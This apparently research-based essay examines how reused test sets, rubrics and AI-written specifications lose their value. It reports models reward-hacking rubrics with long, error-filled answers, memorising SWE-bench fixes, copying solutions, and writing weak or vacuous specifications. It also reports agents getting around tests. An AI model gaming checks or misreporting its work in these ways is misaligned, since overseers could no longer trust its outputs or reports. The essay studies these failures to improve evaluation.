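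Adding carefully chosen random noise to the scores lets a test set answer many more queries accurately. According to *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023), a practical method can answer $k$ adaptive queries accurately with about $\sqrt{k}$ examples, and no practical method does better under a standard cryptographic assumption. A test set of size $n$ therefore supports about $n^2$ queries, or roughly 16 million for 4,000 questions, although the theory leaves out constants that matter in practice.

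### Giving less feedback

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives competitors a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by a margin of $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so most replies contain almost no information however many lists somebody uploads. The error in the best reported score is then at most on the order of

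$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. In the experiment with 4,000 questions, the voting trick badly inflated scores on an ordinary leaderboard but changed scores on the Ladder by no more than chance would. The drawback is that competitors learn nothing about most of their submissions. The protection also assumes that each competitor has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

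*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar safeguard for an analyst who has training data and a separate hidden set. If a prediction rule does about equally well on both, the algorithm only confirms this. If the results differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with some noise added and counts the failure toward a fixed limit. The analyst can then test a number of rules that is exponential in $n$, as long as fewer than about $n^2$ of them fail the comparison.

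The demonstration used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a rule. The rule scored over 63% on the hidden set, although no rule can predict coin flips better than chance. With the safeguard, the same procedure gave a valid estimate of the rule's accuracy.

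### Why many test sets survive

Many heavily used test sets have remained much more reliable than this theory suggests they might. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models also do well on newly collected images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of overfitting. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings by their test scores, which textbooks forbid. This inflated the scores, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

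One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder algorithm. The 2026 experiment was also a milder test than its premise suggests, because Fregonara and colleagues drew 30 random settings for each search and picked the best, so no setting depended on an earlier score. That corresponds to the "luckiest list" column of the table, where theory also predicts little inflation.

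Reinforcement learning is much closer to the other column because training uses the scores to change the model after every batch of answers. The theory also assumes that the hidden answers are right, in which case a larger sample would close the gap. But a rubric that never penalizes false statements has the same gap no matter how many prompts it covers.

### Training a model against rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured what happens in that case. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of five passes, so each rubric graded 80 answers, and a medical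 run produced about a million answers in total.

One judge model graded the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same kind of rubric to answers on 300 prompts kept out of training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel models rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

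A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, largely stopped this deterioration. The panel still rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, but these shares did not grow.

That left the faults that the rubrics don't mention. For the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither method produced a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained model when using the rubrics and the original when judging without them, while the reverse happened on only 8.

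The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. The rubrics were too permissive, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have rewarded many of these answers. Better judging cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both subjects, but the rubric-free judges still preferred the original model in all four main runs.

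The 78.4% figure is probably somewhat high. The "rubric-free" judges had a specification too, because their instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but it counts against the trained model. The judges are also language models, and the researchers trained each configuration only once.

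HealthBench is a useful second test because its physician-written rubrics put more weight, about 22%, on avoiding faults. Excluding ties, judges using those rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without rubrics preferred the original on 57%. The disagreement was smaller but persisted, even though training had used none of these rubrics. The model had apparently learned what rubrics tend to reward in general.

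How quickly a model finds a flaw is hard to predict. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws by giving a bonus for features such as self-praise or particular words. In six of eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two it never did. It tended to find the flaw sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, but rose to 47.4 after training without the bonus.

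### Leaked answers and the life of a benchmark

A benchmark can also become less useful because its answers become known. SWE-bench draws its tasks from public software projects that AI developers also use to train their models. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, over as many as 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. Each of the three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited the changed lines and their line numbers when given only a task's ID. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks each model had memorized.

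OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, partly because they knew requirements that the descriptions left out. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

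The tests accept the same patches as before the leak. Someone who just wants the Django issue resolved loses nothing if the AI remembers the fix. The leak matters to people who use the score to predict how an AI will do on new issues, because they can infer very little about that from a remembered fix.

SWE-bench Pro went from difficult to nearly used up in eight months, as the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI reported these figures when it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Much of the rise is probably real progress, since OpenAI had found only rare and milder leaks in this benchmark, and no model could recite a complete fix. But if about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that fails only 19.7% of all tasks must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or something worse. According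 to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

### What renewal costs

People usually respond to this weakening by hiding the tests, writing new tasks or revising the rubrics. Each works to some extent, but each requires more of the specification work that reuse was supposed to spread over many checks.

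Hiding a standard makes a difference. In the medical study, the original model earned about 25% of the available points when it answered normally and 75% when its instructions included the criteria. The SWE-bench tests were hidden from the AI while it worked, but the answers still leaked because the projects were public. To keep the whole task private, somebody has to write it from scratch. OpenAI does this for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that trained reviewers grade, and calls the approach "resource-intensive". Verdicts can still leak information about a hidden test set, so it also needs something like the Ladder.

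Fresh tasks can be affordable when examples are easy to get. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) proposes a database that charges for each query and uses the money to collect new examples. The total cost of $M$ queries grows as $\log M$ if the user fixes them in advance. If the user may be adaptive, choosing each query after seeing earlier answers, the cost grows as $\sqrt{M}$, so a hundred times as many adaptive queries cost ten times as much.

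That works well if someone can label a new example in seconds, as with a photograph. But the 150 tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours to prepare. Replacing such a benchmark every eight months would take 9,000 hours a year, or four to five people working full time. In the break-even formula, this work is the upkeep term $U/m$, and here each revision takes as much work as the original specification.

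Checking the tasks adds work. Software engineers did at least 7,355 reviews of single tasks for OpenAI across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark.

New tasks solve the problem of remembered answers, but they don't fix a fault that the old and new standards share, as the HealthBench comparison shows. Somebody has to revise the criteria to fix that. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe methods that update rubrics automatically as the model changes. They warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift and the two can reinforce each other's errors.

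People have to notice that a criterion is missing before they can add it. In the medical study, the rubric scores kept improving, and only judging the answers without the rubric revealed the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes less effort, which measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric in its instructions. In their runs, this measure peaked at about the same point in training as the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. But it compares the answers only with what is in the rubric, so it can't detect missing criteria. A team that relies on a specification therefore has to keep judging some outputs directly, with the full effort $h$ that the specification was meant to save.

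### When a formal specification escapes the problem

Repeated use doesn't weaken a specification that has no gap. If $S(x) \subseteq I(x)$ for every input $x$, and the checker never accepts an invalid proof, then every output that passes is good, no matter how many attempts came before or what the producer learned from them. "In order, and a rearrangement of the input" is as good a standard for the billionth sorting program as for the first. An AI can try a million proofs of a theorem without making an invalid one any more likely to pass. A proof also covers every valid input, so the producer has no sample to overfit.

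These conditions are hard to meet because the specification has to cover everything the person cares about, including speed and memory if those matter. A program that takes 77 years to sort twenty people correctly still meets the standard above. A formal specification can also be precise and still allow wrong answers, as the faulty triangle specification does by accepting 999 as an area. If a developer rewarded a model for every program that provably met that specification, training could favor useless programs as strongly as correct ones.

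Checking part of a task exactly brings part of the benefit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that a mistake in applying a rubric only adds noise when scoring a fixed set of answers, but becomes an incentive for the model during training. They trained a model on questions about images and split each rubric in two. Where a criterion had a definite value, such as a time or a position, a program compared the model's value with the correct one. A judge model handled the rest. In their audits, this method accepted fewer bad answers. They still had to guard against overfitting late in training, which was worse when the reward came only from exact checks of the final answer. Requiring only a correct final answer can be too lenient a standard for the whole response.

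Even with a perfect formal specification, a set of theorems is no longer a good test of an AI's mathematical ability once the proofs are public, because the AI may have memorized them. Measuring that ability then requires new theorems. A memorized proof is still valid, so the leak is harmless to someone who only wants the theorems proved.

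## Whether AI-written specifications bring the trust problem back

Experts need time to write a specification and more time to replace one, while an AI can draft one in minutes. But people check a model's outputs because they don't trust the model. If the same model also writes the specification for checking those outputs, they have the same reason to distrust the specification, and anything the model writes to check the specification would need checking too.

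### How the regress can stop

The best reply is that a chain of checks only has to continue until it reaches something people can judge for themselves, and it will if each standard is shorter, clearer or more independent than what it is used to check. Someone who can't follow a sorting program can still understand its specification, "the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input", whether a person or an AI wrote it.

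Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, design a process around this idea. One agent writes the program and a separate agent tests it. Before any code exists, a person approves a "verification contract", which lists what the testing must demonstrate. In their example of a document service, the testing must show that no request by one user can return a document that another user owns, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. The contract also includes a question for the person to settle, which is whether an administrator may read everything. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than with the amount of code. But their experiment had no contracts or approval step, so it doesn't show how reliable a person's approval would be.

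A short, clear specification can still contain the same mistake as the program, which is why independence matters so much.

### What a shared mistake does to the numbers

If 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and the specification misses 10% of those errors for reasons unrelated to what caused them, then 1% of outputs are wrong and pass the check. If half of the errors instead come from a misreading of the request that is also in the specification, the check misses all of that half, which is 5% of outputs. It also misses a tenth of the remaining errors, or another 0.5%, so 5.5% of outputs are wrong and pass.

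In general, let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $s$ the share of errors that come from a shared misreading, and $m$ the share of other errors that the specification misses. The share of outputs that are wrong and pass is

$$p\,\bigl(s + (1-s)\,m\bigr).$$

The table keeps $p$ at 10% and compares an ordinary specification with one that is ten times better at catching errors it doesn't share.

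| Errors from a shared misreading | Wrong and passing, if $m$ = 10% | Wrong and passing, if $m$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| A tenth | 1.90% | 1.09% |
| A quarter | 3.25% | 2.58% |
| Half | 5.50% | 5.05% |
| All | 10.00% | 10.00% |

Once half of the errors are shared, the better specification hardly helps, and in the last row the check achieves nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* similarly argues that if an AI reviewer and the AI that wrote the code come from the same model family and have the same blind spots, together they miss about as much as either would alone.

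These figures are invented, so the practical question is how large the shared part really is. An AI-written specification could come to share the program's errors in at least three ways:

- *Shared misunderstanding.* The model misreads the request, and both the program and the specification follow the misreading.
- *Copying.* The specification describes what the code happens to do.
- *Easy standards.* The specification leaves out or weakens requirements, so the program passes without meeting them.

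### Misunderstandings shared by program and specification

Agents' own tests often pass when their work is wrong. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of these also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. By these figures, the agent's own tests passed in about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests and about 77% of those that passed them, so a pass was almost no evidence that the work was correct.

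Newer models have the same problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 real projects, with each request building on the code from the previous one. The agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 51% of the chains on average. They declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. Models that reviewed finished code were right about whether it was correct 53% of the time. The agents completed 59% of the chains when an outside message told them that verification had failed and they had one chance to repair the code. The message didn't identify the mistake, but it helped because it came from tests the agent hadn't written.

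None of this shows why the agents' tests missed the mistakes. The model may have misunderstood the request, or understood it but failed to test part of it. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports that in most of its agent's failures, the program passed the agent's own tests but failed the held-out ones, and suggests that limited understanding of the task is partly the cause. *FeatureArc* supports this explanation, because tests that targeted every criterion in the request still missed what it asked for, which is hard to explain by missing tests alone.

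If each model had its own typical misreadings, tests from a different model should catch more errors. Two studies looked for this effect and didn't find it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models repair programs after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite changed how they behaved. They then checked each model's repairs with tests from all four. A model's tests did no worse on its own repairs than on other models' repairs, and the test writer's ability seemed to matter more. This comparison covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

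Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that started in a fresh conversation caught more of them than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another provider added nothing, but the builder had understood the specification correctly, so there was no misreading for that model to catch, and the result applies only to tests that the builder didn't think of.

Even if tests written by the model that wrote the code do as well as tests written by a different model, misreadings may still be common. If an ambiguous request misleads most models in the same way, switching models won't help. However, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found faults concentrated in particular models. Of 254 programs that were too slow for large inputs, 209 came from four models and none from the strongest ones. The study picked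 problems where the programs behaved unusually alike or unusually differently, so its results don't show how common shared faults are.

So shared misunderstanding very probably happens, but nobody seems to have measured what proportion of errors it causes. The "half" in the calculation is an illustration, not an estimate.

### Specifications copied from the code

The evidence for copying is much stronger, because researchers have run experiments that change only what the model sees. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. For each one, an agent saw the requirement, the project and one implementation, then wrote checks and scenarios to run them on. The researchers tried the checks on a correct implementation, at least one acceptable variant, and a version that broke the requirement in a way the project's own tests had missed. Checks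 counted as faithful if they rejected only the broken version.

When the agents saw the correct implementation, GLM-5.3 wrote faithful checks for 62.9% of the requirements, GPT-5.6-sol for 61.9%, Claude Opus 5 for 50.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 45.0%. Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks, but showed the agents the broken implementation without telling them it was broken. In both cases, they instructed the agents to follow the requirement and not the code.

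| Model | Faithful, shown correct code | Faithful, shown broken code | Rejected correct code, shown correct code | Rejected correct code, shown broken code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65% | 46% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 0% | 12% |

The models went wrong in two ways. When their checks rejected the broken code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always attributed the rejection to faulty checks. The share of broken versions caught fell from 66% to 33% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75% to 44% for GLM-5.3. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro attributed the rejection to the code instead and caught almost as many broken versions as before. But their checks also enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement, so they often rejected the correct version too.

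The simplest remedy is to have the model write the tests without seeing the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by language models and asked five fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation with only the task description caught 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests didn't close the gap. Models that could see the code seemed to make little use of the task description, since removing it lowered detection by only 1.9 percentage points.

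Starting a fresh conversation takes almost no effort and provides some independence. It still leaves three quarters of the faults undetected, although the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find.

Formal specifications have the same weakness. The COINS study always gave models a correct program, so it couldn't reveal copying. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,403 human-written C programs, 500 correct and 903 faulty, for 500 programming-contest problems. With their thinking modes off, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro were given the requirement and the program and wrote a specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met it. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make the proof fail.

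Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The verifier approved a faulty program in 185 cases across the three models. The specification followed the faulty code in 111 of these cases and was too weak to expose the fault in the other 74.

The verifier rarely proved anything, which helps explain why the models' 2,709 attempts led to only 185 wrong approvals. Even when the program was correct, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Among the simplest faulty programs, which have no branches or loops, it approved 40% with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 31% with DeepSeek's and 13% with GPT-5.5's.

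One of the contest problems shows why copying is tempting. It defines a sequence of patterns, each made by adding a ring of cells to the previous one, and asks for the number of cells in the $n$th. A correct program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it used that formula as the specification, and the verifier approved it immediately. When it was also given the problem, it wrote out the step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. The second specification was closer to the problem statement but counted as a failure. A developer who judges specifications by how many proofs go through will therefore tend to favor ones that repeat the code.

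Writing a formal specification was also worse than a less formal method for judging whether a program is correct. On a subset of the problems, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe in ordinary language what each part of the program does and then give a verdict. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6% of the faulty ones. When the verifier used GPT-5.5's formal specifications, it accepted only about a quarter of the correct programs. Contest problems are small and unusually precise, so specifications for ordinary software may be even harder to get right. Models may do better when they can use their thinking modes.

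### Specifications that are easy to satisfy

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, tested models working only from specifications they had written themselves. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model writes a specification from the request and then a program, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification. A separate automatic check compares the specification with a hand-written list of requirements that the model never sees.

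On average, the verifier approved 71% of the programs by DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, but only about 44% of the programs were both approved and had a specification covering every requirement on the list. Nearly four in ten of the verified programs were therefore proved against a specification that left out part of the request. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with about 60% of its programs meeting both conditions, but nearly three in ten of its verified programs also had incomplete specifications. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the automatic check doesn't count clauses it can't interpret.

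Helping the model fix its programs did little to close this gap. When DeepSeek V3.2 could use the verifier's error messages to repair its C programs, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60. Only 11 of those also had a complete specification, up from 8, so most of the extra passes were against incomplete specifications.

Qian and colleagues had the models list the requirements one by one before writing the specification. On the Rust problems, Kimi-K2.7-Code's average coverage of the requirements rose from 70% to 76%, but its number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Some of the new specifications may have been needlessly complicated, but more complete specifications are also harder to satisfy. Rewarding a model only for verified programs therefore favors specifications that leave requirements out.

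When the researchers supplied a hand-written specification instead, 87% to 98% of Claude Sonnet 5's programs passed, depending on the language. This is good evidence for the hidden-generation objection, because the model could write and prove most of the programs once someone had written the specification. Human-written criteria had a similar advantage in RubricBench.

A specification can be so weak that every possible program satisfies it. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give the example of an assertion that a list has at least zero elements. Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *FVSpec*, found a subtler case when they had Claude models translate tests of Python programs into Lean theorems. When the agent couldn't work out what type of value a function returned, it used a type with only one possible value,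 then stated that the function returns that value. The theorem looks like a claim about the program but can't be false. A simple text search finds this particular pattern. Dougherty and colleagues also warn that an AI can get past Lean's proof checker by "changing the question", for example by adding an assumption.

These studies show that models often write specifications that are too easy to satisfy, but not that they do it to get code to pass. In VeriCodeBench, the model had to finalize its specification before writing the program and couldn't weaken it afterwards, so most of the gaps are probably oversights. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 came closest to weakening under pressure in SpecGuardBench, when their checks rejected the code they had been shown, but they may have believed that the code was right. Deliberate weakening is still plausible, because in research cited by Sion and April,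 agents often changed or got around tests that conflicted with the specification.

### Tests that reject good work

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran these tests on 82,579 patches, about a third of them correct. The tests had a larger problem with rejecting correct patches than with accepting incorrect ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models generally preferred easy standards. The table gives results for five of the twelve configurations the study compared.

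| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |

The last column is a strict measure. An average issue has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones, and a single wrong verdict counts as failure on the whole issue. The tests must also fail on the original code and pass on the human fix. The researchers removed issues that were easy for most agents, so ordinary issues would give better results.

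A user who has one patch to judge would care more about the middle columns. If half of the patches are correct, then by GPT-5.6-sol's average rates, a patch that passes its tests has at least an 81% chance of being correct, up from 50%. But the user would also throw away half of the correct patches.

Some of these mistakes are disagreements about what the issue requires. Lu and colleagues label a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, and they describe a case from the web server Caddy where that label is debatable. The server failed to start when its default setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test didn't check the order of the addresses, but the official tests did. Its test also required an error message if the list was empty, which the official tests didn't. The issue mentions neither requirement, so both test writers went beyond it.

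### Letting the AI write only part of the standard

Independence is easier to get when the model doesn't supply the correct answers. Chen and colleagues' programs had worked before the software update, so the correct answers came from running the old program on the old version. The AI only had to choose inputs that would reveal a difference.

When the tests used only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost model, read the release notes for the update and suggested up to three more inputs for each program. Adding these inputs reduced the share to 7%, nearly the same as adding one input that the researchers had written. A badly chosen input wastes a test, but it can't make a wrong answer count as right.

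The protection was weaker in harder conditions. When the researchers added wrong repairs that behaved normally on typical inputs, the AI's inputs failed to expose about 15% of them. In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a list of possible repairs, and the researchers supplied the extra input. This input reduced the share of wrong programs that went undetected from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but the share that went undetected fell only from 71% to 48%.

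The method also depends on knowing when people still want the old behavior. Chen and colleagues had the model label which of its inputs should still give the old result. When they kept only those inputs, 16% of wrong repairs got through instead of 7%, because the model often mislabeled the inputs that revealed a change. It was good at finding where the behavior might differ, but much worse at deciding which behavior was right.

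### Whether a person can end the regress by reading

The reply to the regress ultimately relies on a person reading something short and noticing if it is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this so far, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, small functions with descriptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written assertions about the functions' results, each only a line or two long, which the programmers saw alongside the code.

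The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Experience with programming or with writing assertions made no measurable difference. Plain English explanations didn't help overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

The function with the largest gap returns the sorted common elements of two lists, without repeats. In one version, the assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it would reject the right answer whenever that list contained a shared number twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong.

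"Incorrect" in this study meant that an assertion rejected some right answer, so the 49% figure concerns over-strict specifications. Over-permissive specifications are more dangerous because they let bad work through. Even the "correct" assertion for the same function always accepts an empty list, like the GPT-4 specification that Lahiri describes. Kaufman and colleagues separately asked participants to rate how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the assertions could catch.

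If readers caught half of all faulty specifications, regardless of the type of fault, the 5.5% in the earlier calculation would fall to 2.75%. That reduction would be useful, but 2.75% is still well above the 1% that independent errors would give. Readers who did as well as the participants in this study would also reject about a quarter of the good specifications.

The assertions came from old models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to spot. The participants also had no stake in the result, and someone responsible for the software might read more carefully. The five experts who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem noticed that it was too weak, but they were specialists working on a single statement.

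Other evidence about human readers is weaker. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with training in formal specification rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. They judged how useful and accurate the specifications seemed, but the study didn't test whether they could find errors, so it provides little evidence about whether it is safe to stop checking once readers approve.

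Chen and colleagues offer a small example of people checking an AI's judgment of specifications. An AI audit flagged 20 of their 73 task specifications as too strict. Three reviewers, including an author of the study, then examined a sample that included 11 of those 20 and rejected all of the AI's objections to them. The reviewers may have been too lenient, but removing the disputed checks didn't change the verdict on any repair.

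Kaufman and colleagues also watched ten programmers think aloud as they judged assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer decided an assertion was wrong, they had worked through a specific input and result on which it failed. Most already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. In the main experiment, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took an average of 123 seconds, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.

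## Checking a specification without solving the task

A computer can check thousands of specific inputs and results in a minute, so it might find faults that human readers miss. But somebody has to tell it which results are right. If that takes a complete solution, nobody can check a specification without first solving the task, and the hidden-generation objection is not weakened.

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and an AI drafts a specification requiring that the result be in the list and that some number in the list be larger. For the list [5, 9, 2, 7], the right answer is 7, but the draft also accepts 5 and 2, because 9 is larger than both.

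### Right answers and wrong ones

The simplest check takes an input with a known answer and confirms that the specification accepts that answer. The draft passes, but a specification that required every other number to be smaller than the result would fail, because 9 is not smaller than 7. This check can expose a specification that is too strict, but it cannot expose one that is too permissive, because even a specification that accepted every output would pass.

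To test whether a specification is too permissive, a tester changes the known answer and checks whether the specification rejects the result. The draft rejects 9, because nothing in the list is larger, and 8, because it isn't in the list. But it wrongly accepts 5, so a tester who tried only 9 and 8 would miss the fault. Lahiri considers this the harder of the two checks, partly because the wrong answers should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong answers, such as off-by-one results, and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects.

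Lahiri points out that both checks work before anyone has written a program. The checks revealed three wrong labels and two specifications with copy-and-paste errors among Dafny specifications that people had already labelled by hand.

Someone still has to supply the known answers. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) uses a test oracle for this, but doesn't derive the specification itself from existing code, which may contain bugs. Anyone can supply the answer for a list of four numbers, but for the 1,000th prime, finding even one known answer takes as much work as the task.

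### Two answers to one question

A computer can test a specification by searching for two different outputs that both pass for the same input. For the list 5, 9, 2, 7, the draft accepts both 5 and 2. A list has only one second-largest number, so even without the right answer, 7, the computer can establish that at least one of these outputs is wrong.

Suppose the author now tightens the draft to say that the result is in the list and exactly one distinct value in the list is larger. No search will find two outputs that pass. If $r$ and $s$ both passed and $r$ was the smaller, there would be a value $t$ above $s$, so that

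$$r < s < t.$$

Then two values would be larger than $r$, and the specification allows only one.

But "the result is the largest number in the list" also accepts exactly one output, which is wrong. The search gives false alarms when several answers are acceptable, for example, when two people of the same age can appear in either order.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) automated both the search and the proof. To prove that a specification allows only one output, the tool has the verifier compare two calls to the same function, using only the specification. To prove that it allows several, the tool finds a second program that also meets the specification, and an input on which the two programs differ. It settled 91.3% of 3,910 cases automatically. Successful proofs that a specification was over-permissive typically took about 35 seconds.

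One of the specifications was for a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but it required only that the number not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung 463 units up and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

Silva and colleagues could expose 69% of a sample of 431 over-permissive specifications just by replacing the program with one that returned default values.

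Human reviewers had missed some of these faults. In one benchmark, they had labelled 185 specifications as strong, but 19 of those allowed more than one output. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports a similar result for 50 expert-written examples. Another team had already reviewed them and found about 10% faulty, but an automatic check found nine more with an ambiguous specification or an error in the code.

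The search in *DafnyCert* starts from a program that already meets the specification, so it still needs a solution of sorts. A specification can also allow exactly one output for every input and still not match the task description, as happened with one human-labelled specification.

### Errors in published benchmarks

LeetProof, a 2026 system that writes specifications, programs and proofs in Lean, checks a specification against known answers and searches for other outputs that satisfy it. It does this through *property-based testing*, in which a person states a property and a computer tries many generated inputs to find a counterexample. People usually use the technique to test programs. *Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 40 Python projects in which each property-based test caught about 50 times as many deliberate errors as the average unit test.

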